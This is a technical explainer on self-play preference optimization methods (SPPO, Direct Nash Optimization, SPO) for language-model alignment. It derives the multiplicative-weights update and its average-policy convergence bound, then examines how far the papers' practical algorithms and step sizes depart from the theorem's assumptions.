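# Self-play preference optimization and the multiplicative weights update: SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and SPO

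## The preference game and the exponential-weights update

Self-play preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between its own outputs. The model answers the same question several times, a judge picks the better answer from each pair, and training raises the probability of the answers that tend to win. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Today the judge is often a second model instead of a person.

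SPPO, DNO and SPO all start from the multiplicative weights update, a rule from 1990s learning theory for playing a repeated game. If a player follows this rule against a copy of itself, its average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a strategy that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) by Wu, Sun and colleagues presents SPPO, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues presents DNO. Both methods train language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) by Swamy, Dann and colleagues presents SPO, and most of its experiments use simulated robots.

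### Preferences that no score can represent

A *prompt* $x$ is a model's input text, and a *response* $y$ is its output text. A *policy* $\pi$ is a model described by its probabilities, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive token of $y$. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this product for any response, even one the model would rarely write.

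The *preference function* $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ as a reply to $x$. For Wu and colleagues, the judge is a human annotator or a language model that returns 1 or 0 for each comparison, and the preference function is the average verdict. A value of 0.7 can therefore come from one noisy judge or from a pool of judges who disagree. The only requirement is that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to one, $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$, so a response ties with itself at 1/2.

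In particular, it leaves room for loops. Take three responses called rock, paper and scissors, where paper always beats rock, scissors always beats paper and rock always beats scissors. Now try to give each response a score $r$ such that the winner of every pair has the higher one. The three results require

$$r(\text{paper}) > r(\text{rock}) > r(\text{scissors}) > r(\text{paper}),$$

which is impossible. Preferences with such a loop are *intransitive*. The Bradley-Terry model, on which standard RLHF relies, assumes that every response does have a score and sets $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under that formula the response with the higher score wins more than half the time, so a loop can never appear, a restriction that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts as a decisive disadvantage.

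Real preferences can form cycles. Wu and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which individual people made inconsistent choices. Aggregation is a more worrying source of cycles because it can produce them even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. In the pooled preferences, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to this pool should be equal for all three, but a finite sample will put one response slightly ahead. A policy that maximizes the score will then produce that response almost every time, although two thirds of the raters prefer one particular alternative to it. Swamy and colleagues criticize reward models in general because a tiny difference in the fitted scores can change the optimal policy completely.

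It is less clear how often such loops occur in the data that developers use. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Rémi Munos and colleagues that a model trained to predict the winner of a pair directly was more accurate than a Bradley-Terry score. This is suggestive, but a model that reads both responses together might do better for reasons unrelated to loops.

### The game and its equilibrium

The *win rate* of a response against a policy is the average of the preference function when the policy supplies the opposing response:

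$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Averaging again over $y$ drawn from a policy $\pi$ gives the win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$, $P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)$, and averaging over prompts gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$.

In the *preference game*, two players each pick a policy, and each receives the win rate of its own policy against the other's. The game is constant-sum because the two payoffs always add up to one, and symmetric because swapping the players swaps the payoffs. Munos and colleagues proposed this game as a goal for training language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It has since been used beyond text, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a version of it to diffusion models.

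Any policy has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against itself. Two independent samples from the same policy are interchangeable, so

$$P(\pi \succ \pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x)\big] = 1 - P(\pi \succ \pi).$$

A *Nash equilibrium policy* $\pi^*$ is one that no other policy beats more than half the time, so $P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge 1/2$ for every $\pi$. Some papers call it the von Neumann winner or the Minimax Winner. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists when the set of responses is finite. By the theorem, the payoffs that the two players can secure for themselves add up to the total payoff of 1. The game is symmetric, so each player can secure 1/2, which is the *value* of the game.

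In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option with probability 1/3. Each sampled choice still loses to one of the others, but no single choice beats the policy consistently. Swamy and colleagues note that when preferences do follow a score, the equilibrium coincides with the policy that maximizes that score.

Distance from equilibrium needs a measure, and the usual one is the *duality gap*. For a policy $\pi$ that both players use, it is

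$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1.$$

The second form follows because one player's win rate is one minus the other's. A policy that always plays rock loses every time to paper and has a gap of 1. A policy that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses to paper with probability $0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625$ and has a gap of 0.25. The uniform policy has a gap of 0. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states that the gap is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. Because the formula takes a maximum over opponents, the gap depends on the most damaging one. A good win rate against one fixed opponent, such as the GPT-4 Turbo answers used in the SPPO and DNO benchmarks, therefore puts no upper bound on the gap.

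### The update, factor by factor

The exponential-weights update (also called multiplicative weights, Hedge or, in this setting, soft policy iteration) turns the policy $\pi_t$ of round $t$ into the next one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big).$$

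The first factor is the old probability, so a response that the old policy could never write stays at zero for good. The exponential rewards a response for its win rate against the current policy. The *step size* $\eta$ controls how strongly. $Z_t(x)$, the *normalizing constant*, makes the new probabilities add up to one; it depends on the prompt but is the same for every response. Here is one round with $\eta = 1$, starting from the policy that favours rock:

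| Response | Old probability | Win rate | Exponential factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.649 | 0.498 |
| Paper | 0.250 | 0.625 | 1.868 | 0.282 |
| Scissors | 0.250 | 0.375 | 1.455 | 0.220 |

The normalizing constant is 1.655. Paper gains, since it beats the response that the policy overuses, and scissors pays for it. Rock barely moves.

Taking logarithms gives the form that the training methods work with:

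$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

The left side is the *log-ratio* of the response, which takes little compute to get from a language model. The right side is harder to compute because both the win rate and $Z_t(x)$ are sums over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ responses of length 100.

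The exponential may look arbitrary. It falls out of an optimization problem in which the new policy should beat the old one while staying close to it. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Write $\beta = 1/\eta$. Solving the log-ratio equation for the win rate and averaging over $y$ drawn from an arbitrary policy $\pi$ gives

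$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) = \beta \log Z_t(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}),$$

with all the divergences taken at the prompt $x$. The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_{t+1}$. So the update is the exact maximizer of win rate against the current policy minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from it. Rosset and colleagues draw a corollary. The old policy itself scores 1/2 on this objective, hence the new one scores at least 1/2 and must beat its predecessor by at least the size of the penalty. In the example the new policy beats the old one 50.8% of the time. With intransitive preferences, however, beating one's predecessor every round is compatible with going round in a circle.

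### Where the rule comes from, and why one player is enough

Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced the rule under the name Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. In their example, a gambler splits his stake on each horse race among several friends and wants to do almost as well as if he had backed the luckiest friend throughout. After every race, he multiplies each friend's weight by a fixed number between 0 and 1 raised to the power of that friend's loss, then renormalizes the weights. This becomes the update above when the friends are responses, the loss is $1 - P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ and the fixed number is $e^{-\eta}$. Each weight is then multiplied by $e^{-\eta}\exp(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x))$, and the first factor, $e^{-\eta}$, cancels in the normalization because it is the same for all responses.

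Freund and Schapire built on the weighted majority algorithm of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. They applied the multiplicative weights rule to repeated games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) and again in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Wu and colleagues take their convergence proof from the 1999 article. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the rule as a soft version of fictitious play, a related idea from economics in which a player responds to how often the opponent has played each move.

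In their 1997 analysis, Freund and Schapire assume only that losses are bounded. An adversary may choose the losses, even after seeing the gambler's current split. This is important for self-play because when a policy trains against itself, its opponent changes every round, and a response with a high win rate in one round may have a low one in the next.

Swamy and colleagues show that a single policy can play both sides of the two-player game, which is what *self-play* means here. Because the game is symmetric, if both players start from the same policy, every response has the same win rate for either player. Both players therefore apply the same update and arrive at the same new policy, and the argument repeats in each later round. A second large model would also double the memory needed, and adversarial training of one network against another is notoriously unstable.

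### The DPO loss

One more formula belongs to the common stock, because DNO ends up using it. Standard RLHF maximizes a score $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally the one from which training starts, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. This is the optimization problem of the previous pages with a fixed score in place of the win rate, and it has the same kind of solution, with $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues saw in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one can turn the solution around and read the score off the policy, as $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. What remains is the DPO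 loss for a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference policy in the denominators.

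If DPO runs in rounds and resets the reference to the latest policy each time, the log-ratios in its loss become those of the exponential-weights update. But the update requires each log-ratio to track a win rate, while DPO fits a Bradley-Terry score to pairwise comparisons. Swamy and colleagues construct a three-response game in which the optimal DPO policy, for a uniform reference, is not the equilibrium.

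### Two letters with too many meanings

The papers use $\eta$ in different ways that are easy to confuse. Rosset and colleagues call $\eta$ a learning rate but divide by it, so a larger value gives a smaller step. Swamy and colleagues multiply by $\eta$ but measure preference from −1 to 1, which doubles the effect of a given value. From here on, $\eta$ multiplies a win rate between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1/\eta$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

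| Work | Factor as printed | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{win rate})$ | their $\eta$ is $\eta$ |
| Rosset and colleagues | $\exp(\text{win rate}/\eta)$ | their $\eta$ is $\beta$ |
| Swamy and colleagues | $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{preference})$, from −1 to 1 | their $\eta$ is $\eta/2$ |
| Freund and Schapire | $\beta^{\text{loss}}$ | their $\beta$ is $e^{-\eta}$ |

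SPPO, DNO and SPO all cite the exponential-weights update, but none runs it exactly. SPPO fits log-ratios to win rates estimated from a few samples, DNO in practice minimizes the DPO loss on selected pairs, and SPO passes win rates as rewards to an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm. These differences raise the question of how much of the original update's guarantee carries over to the trained models.

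## What the average-policy guarantee says and what it assumes

The guarantee for the exact update applies to the *average policy* $\bar\pi_T$, which picks one of the iterates $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ uniformly at random and generates the whole response with it. Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues shows that the duality gap of this policy is $O(1/\sqrt{T})$.

### Regret

*Regret* compares what a player earned with what a single fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. If the opponents over $T$ rounds were $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$, the player's regret against a fixed *comparator* $\pi$ is

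$$R_T(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[P(\pi \succ \mu_t) - P(\pi_t \succ \mu_t)\big].$$

The definition holds the opponents' play fixed, although real opponents might have reacted to $\pi$. A learning rule is *no-regret* if its regret per round goes to zero against every comparator, whatever the opponents do. Ha (2026) traces the link between low regret and equilibrium to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s, in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. Swamy and colleagues prove their version of the theorem for any no-regret rule, including gradient descent, while Wu and colleagues prove theirs for exponential weights.

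### The proof

Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. For now, let the opponent $\mu_t$ be arbitrary, so that the update multiplies each probability by $\exp(\eta\,P(y \succ \mu_t))$ and renormalizes. The proof tracks how far the current policy is from the comparator, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$. Averaging the log-ratio equation over responses drawn from $\pi$ gives the change in one round:

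$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\,P(\pi \succ \mu_t).$$

In the earlier round of rock, paper, scissors, the policy played against itself with $\eta = 1$. If the comparator always plays paper, the divergence before the update is $-\log 0.25 = 1.386$, because the old policy gave paper a probability of 0.25. The new policy gives it 0.282, so the divergence falls to 1.265. The formula gives the same change, $\log 1.655 - 0.625 = -0.121$.

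A comparator that keeps winning therefore pulls the policy towards itself. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so this cannot go on for long. To turn the idea into a bound, the proof needs an upper limit on $\log Z_t$, which Hoeffding's lemma supplies:

$$\log Z_t \le \eta\,P(\pi_t \succ \mu_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) derives the lemma in full. The second derivative of $\log Z_t$ with respect to $\eta$ is a variance of the win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this variance is at most 1/4, and integrating that bound twice gives $\eta^2/8$.

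Now add up the changes over all $T$ rounds. The intermediate divergences cancel, and the final one is at least zero, which leaves

$$R_T(\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

*Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) credits bounds of this kind to Vovk, to Littlestone and Warmuth, and to Freund and Schapire. The constant 8 applies when payoffs are between 0 and 1. When payoffs range from −1 to 1, as in *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026), the constant is 2.

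So far the opponents could be anyone. Self-play sets $\mu_t = \pi_t$. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the player's own total is $T/2$ however well or badly it learns, and the regret bound becomes a limit on the comparator's total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{T}{2} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

This step requires that, for any two responses, the probabilities that each beats the other add up to one. *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant that adjusts the judge's verdicts for how similar the responses are, therefore has to prove that its adjusted game is still constant-sum before it can claim the same guarantee.

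The last step is linearity. When $\pi$ plays against the average policy, its opponent's response comes from each iterate with probability $1/T$, so $P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T)$ is exactly the mean of the $T$ win rates $P(\pi \succ \pi_t)$. Dividing by $T$ gives the guarantee:

$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \frac{1}{2} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the opponent's *edge*, and the duality gap is twice the largest edge. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)/T}$, where the two terms are equal and sum to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)/(2T)}$. Since the edge goes to zero as $T$ grows, the argument also shows that an unbeatable policy exists, and *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* offers its analysis as a new proof of the minimax theorem.

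The theorem that Wu and colleagues use from that article gives a second term of roughly $\eta/4$ for small $\eta$, whereas Hoeffding's lemma gives $\eta/8$.

### What the proof needs

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The update uses the exact win rate of every response | The formula for the change in KL divergence |
| The trained model equals the target of the update | The same formula, again in each of the $T$ rounds |
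| The step size is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | The balance between the two terms of the bound |
| There are many rounds | The division of the starting divergence by $\eta T$ |
| The output is the uniform mixture of all iterates | Linearity |

Wu and colleagues assume *realizability*, which means that the model class contains the exact target of each update. They also assume that each policy exactly minimizes the training loss, so their proof can start from the exact update. The loss in the theorem uses the true win rates. They state only informally that the loss using estimates from $K$ sampled responses recovers the exact loss as $K$ goes to infinity.

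Exactness requires much more than a small training loss. The SPPO loss averages the squared error of the log-ratio over responses that the current policy writes. If a response has probability $e^{-50}$, its log-ratio can be wrong by 1,000 and still add only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ to the loss. But the proof must hold for every comparator, including one that always writes this response, and for that comparator the full error enters the divergence formula. Wu and colleagues list this problem among their limitations, noting that the theory needs an expressive enough model class and generated data that cover the space well.

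Suppose the update is exact except that its estimated win rates are off by up to $\varepsilon$ for each response. Rerunning the proof with these errors (a calculation, not a result in the papers) adds $2\varepsilon$ to the bound on the edge and slightly enlarges the $\eta/8$ term. The extra $2\varepsilon$ does not shrink as $T$ grows, so if the estimates have a persistent bias of 0.05, the guarantee cannot rule out an edge of 0.10, however long training runs.

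Random errors are less damaging because they tend to cancel over the rounds. Swamy and colleagues prove an extension in which the learner receives only one sampled comparison per round. It divides the observed preference by the probability of the option it sampled, which makes the estimate correct on average, and it mixes in a little uniform exploration. The average policy still approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the set of policies is finite. However, in the standard analysis of such feedback, regret grows with the square root of the number of options, whereas with full feedback it grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. With $10^{450}$ possible responses, learning would take far too many rounds unless the method could generalize from one response to another, and the theorem does not cover such generalization.

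The mixture also has to be over whole responses. Suppose one iterate always writes "heads heads" and another always writes "tails tails". The average policy writes each of these half the time. If a sampler instead picked an iterate afresh for every word, it would write "heads tails" a quarter of the time, which neither iterate ever does. Averaging the weights of the two networks would give a third policy. Linearity applies only when one iterate is drawn for the whole response, which Swamy and colleagues call a trajectory-level mixture. The bound also does not carry over to a single iterate. If a player cycles through always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, its average policy is optimal, but each iterate always loses to some opponent.

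### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The following figures are calculated from the bound with the best step size. Reducing the bound on the edge to $e$ takes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)/(2e^2)$ rounds. An edge can never exceed 1/2, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ is more than twice the divergence. The divergence is measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. For example, a comparator that always writes one response of starting probability $\exp(-50)$ is 50 nats away.

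| Opponent | Divergence from the start (nats) | Rounds before the bound says anything | Rounds for an edge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four equally likely responses | 1.4 | 3 | 280 |
| The best of 64 samples from the starting model | at most 4.2 | 9 | 830 |
| One response of probability $e^{-50}$ | 50 | 101 | 10,000 |
| One of $10^{450}$ equally likely responses | 1,036 | 2,073 | 207,000 |

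Wu and colleagues train for three rounds. With $T = 3$ and a uniform starting policy over $K$ responses, the bound on the edge is $\sqrt{\log K / 6}$, which is 0.48 for four responses and 0.52 for five. Since the edge can't exceed 0.5 anyway, the bound is informative only if the model has at most four possible responses.

A probability of $e^{-50}$ is ordinary for a response of 100 tokens, since even a fairly confident model that gives each token a probability of about 0.61 on average reaches it. At the same confidence per token, a response of 500 tokens is 250 nats from the start, and the value in the last column of the table would be 50,000.

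One term of the bound covers slow movement away from the starting policy, and the other, $\eta/8$, covers overshooting. Because the win rates of two responses differ by at most 1, the ratio between their probabilities can change by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$ in one round. A response that starts $e^{50}$ times less likely than another therefore cannot become as likely until $\eta T$ reaches 50. Over three rounds, that requires a step size of about 17, which makes $\eta/8$ larger than 2. Large steps can overshoot by concentrating the policy's probability on responses that beat the previous policy but lose to other responses. At 10,000 rounds, the best step size is 0.2, and the ratio changes by at most 22% per round.

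With a fixed step size, the term $\eta/8$ does not shrink as the number of rounds $T$ grows. When $\eta \geq 4$, this term alone is at least 1/2, so the bound is vacuous for every $T$. The SPPO experiments use a step size of about 1,000.

The best $\eta$ depends on the number of rounds $T$, so $T$ also has to be known, or at least guessed, in advance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) assumes that $T$ is known to simplify its analysis of Hedge.

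### The constant inside $O(1/\sqrt{T})$

Nothing in the theorem as Wu and colleagues state it hints at these magnitudes, because the $O$ notation hides the constant. They want a bound that does not mention the comparator, so they replace the divergence with the largest absolute log-probability that the starting model gives to any response,

$$L = \max_y \big|\log \pi_1(y)\big|.$$

No comparator is further away than $L$, so the replacement is safe. This bound also explains why the guarantee requires a finite set of responses and a starting model that gives each a nonzero probability. According to the appendix, $L$ can be seen as a "(large) constant".

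$L$ is very large for whole responses. Among $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-450}$ or less, so $L$ is at least 1,036 nats. For a trained language model, $L$ will easily exceed this figure, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and the model gives them far less than an equal share of the probability.

Their choice of step size makes the constant worse. They set $\eta = L/\sqrt{T}$, and the overshooting term becomes roughly $L/(4\sqrt{T})$, in proportion to $L$. A step size proportional to $\sqrt{L/T}$ would have made the whole bound grow only with $\sqrt{L}$. For $L = 1{,}036$, an edge of 0.05 takes about 207,000 rounds with the best step size in the bound derived above, and more than 20 million with theirs. (Their printed proof also contains a harmless slip. With this step size, the divergence term should be $1/\sqrt{T}$. They print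 $\sqrt{L/T}$, which is larger whenever $L$ exceeds 1, so the inequality still holds.)

For SPO, the constant is different. Swamy and colleagues apply Hedge separately at every step of a trajectory with $H$ steps and $|A|$ possible actions, and obtain a gap of at most $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$ on their scale from −1 to 1. For a language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the bound would be about $2{,}600/\sqrt{T}$. The gap cannot exceed 2 on that scale, so the bound would be uninformative before about 1.7 million rounds. Swamy and colleagues do not propose using it this way. They note that for language models the method reduces to Hedge over complete responses, so the smaller numbers in the table apply.

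### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Even when the bound gives no useful guarantee, a model may well be close to equilibrium after three rounds, but the theorem would not explain why. The bound is also a worst case, so a better analysis might give a useful guarantee at the small values of $T$ that people use.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* sets the sharper analysis of Hedge as an exercise and notes that the resulting regret bound matches the lower bound, so it cannot be improved against arbitrary opponents. Any improvement must use the fact that the opponent in self-play is a copy of the player. In the worst case of Hoeffding's lemma, half the responses always win and half always lose. This is impossible in self-play, because the winners would also have to beat each other. Ruling out this case lowers the required number of rounds by a constant factor.

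Swamy and colleagues get a faster rate in a special case. If one policy beats every other by at least $\Delta$, and none of the others beats another by more than $\Delta$, the average policy's gap shrinks like $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound includes a constant proportional to the number of policies over which Hedge runs, so although it works for a handful of options, it is useless when the options are all possible responses.

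Ha obtains a rate of $1/T$ without assuming a clear winner, but for a different update, Optimistic Hedge, which uses the latest round's loss to predict the next one. The exponent of its update contains twice the latest loss minus the one before, where plain Hedge has only the latest loss. Ha proves that when all players use Optimistic Hedge with a small enough constant step size, their regret stays below a fixed number however long they play. That number depends on how many actions there are, and the proof is nonconstructive, so nobody can yet say how large it is for a given game. The result again applies to play averaged over time.

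### How the papers word the guarantee

Swamy and colleagues state their theorem for the average policy, which the theoretical version of their algorithm returns. In their list of contributions, they leave out the averaging and write that SPO converges to an approximate Minimax Winner. Wu and colleagues write "on average" where they introduce the update and name the mixture in the theorem, but in their list of contributions they also leave this out and write that the algorithm itself "provably" converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

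Of the three papers, Direct Nash Optimization is the most candid about the limits of the average-policy guarantee. Rosset and colleagues say that DNO converges only on average and that deploying the mixture would be unrealistic. Their introduction claims a proof of this convergence, but their theorem only bounds the distance between the trained policy and the exact target in a single round. For the behaviour over many rounds, they cite the SPO paper, whose result assumes that every update is exact. They "expect" the errors of the individual rounds to add up on top of that result, which is plausible but unproven.

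Later papers vary in how they state the guarantee. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, write that SPPO "converges to the NE", without mentioning the average, realizability or the step size. Two of them, Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, also co-wrote SPPO, so this is not an outsider's misreading. The omission matters because *RSPO* claims last-iterate convergence for its own method, on a regularized version of the game, and a reader comparing the two could easily take both claims to be about the trained model.

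*S-SPPO* (June 2026) includes a corollary that bounds the duality gap of the average policy and states realizability as an assumption. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) plots only the average policy's duality gap in its experiments for algorithms that have "only average-iterate convergence guarantees".

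## SPPO: regressing log-ratios on estimated win rates

SPPO turns the exponential-weights update into a regression problem. It trains the model until each response's log-ratio is close to the value given by the update.

### From the update to the loss

Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch by squared error, averaged over prompts and over responses that the current policy writes:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

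This is the loss in the convergence theorem, and the exact update minimizes it by making every squared term zero. The practical algorithm has to approximate both the win rate and $Z_t(x)$.

For the win rate, it samples $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the prompt and lets them play each other:

$$\hat P(y_i \succ \pi_t \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y_i \succ y_k \mid x).$$

The sum includes $k = i$, where the response ties with itself. This pulls the estimate towards 1/2. With five samples, a response whose true win rate is 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.74 on average.

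More samples could also give an estimate of $Z_t(x)$, at the cost of more calls to the judge. Wu and colleagues instead replace $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$. The SPPO loss for a single response is then

$$\ell_{\text{SPPO}}(y) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2.$$

A response that wins more than half its comparisons has a positive target, and training raises its probability. A response that wins less than half has a negative target. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage over DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. DPO training can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the loser's falls faster. (DNO's derivation also works with differences, in which $\log Z_t(x)$ cancels, so it never needs a value for the constant.)

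### One round of training

Wu and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They did not use the responses in the dataset.

In each round, the current model generates five responses to every prompt. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model by Dongfu Jiang and colleagues, compares them in pairs. It takes the prompt and two responses and outputs a number $s$ for how much better the first response is than the second, and $\sigma(s)$ is used as the probability that the first is preferred. Because PairRM scores pairs rather than individual responses, its preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

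Training uses only two of the five responses, the ones with the highest and lowest average scores against the others. The remaining three serve only as opponents in the win-rate estimates. The pipeline in the code repository that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) released does not support any number of responses other than five.

The step size is $\eta = 1000$ and the learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Each round is one pass through about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 310 gradient steps. The new model then writes responses to the next 20,000 prompts, and the prompts run out after three rounds. *S-SPPO* reports that SPPO with the Llama model takes about 66 minutes per round on eight H100 GPUs, including about 49 minutes to write and judge the responses.

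Discarding three of every five responses changes the regression. The theorem's loss averages over all the policy's responses, but training uses only the two of five with the highest and lowest estimated win rates, so a middling response gets no correction. Selection also inflates the winner's estimated win rate. Suppose all responses have a strict order and the judge is always right. The best of five then has a true win rate of 5/6 on average, or about 0.83, but its estimated win rate is always 0.9, because it beats the other four and ties with itself.

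Splitting the prompts across rounds matters more, because the theorem treats each prompt as a separate game and needs $T$ updates in that game. In SPPO's experiments, each prompt belongs to one third of the data, so the model trains on it in one round. In the other two, its responses to that prompt change only through generalization from other prompts. *S-SPPO* copies this split and gives preventing overfitting as the reason, which is sensible, but the split makes even $T = 3$ a generous value to use in the bound.

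### How far $\eta/2$ is from $\log Z$

A policy that plays itself has an average win rate of exactly 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and therefore

$$\log Z_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}\big] \;\ge\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big] = \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all the responses that the policy can write have the same win rate. Otherwise $\eta/2$ is too small, and for small $\eta$ the error is about

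$$\log Z_t(x) - \frac{\eta}{2} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big].$$

Hoeffding's lemma, which the convergence proof already uses, bounds the error by $\eta^2/8$. This is about 0.001 when $\eta = 0.1$, so the constant would be harmless at the small step sizes for which the theorem is informative.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by supposing that the verdict on each pair is a coin flip, 0 or 1 with equal chance. As $K$ grows, every response then has a win rate close to 1/2, and $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$. This limit holds $\eta$ fixed while $K$ goes to infinity, which is a long way from $K = 5$ and $\eta = 1000$. Under the same coin-flip assumption, the constant for $K$ sampled opponents is

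$$\log Z = K \log\frac{1 + e^{\eta/K}}{2},$$

because the number of wins has a binomial distribution. For five opponents and $\eta = 1000$ this gives 996.5, almost twice the 500 that SPPO uses. One response in 32 beats all five opponents by luck, and the exponential is so steep that these lucky responses make up nearly the whole sum. Getting within 10 nats of 500 would take about 12,500 opponents.

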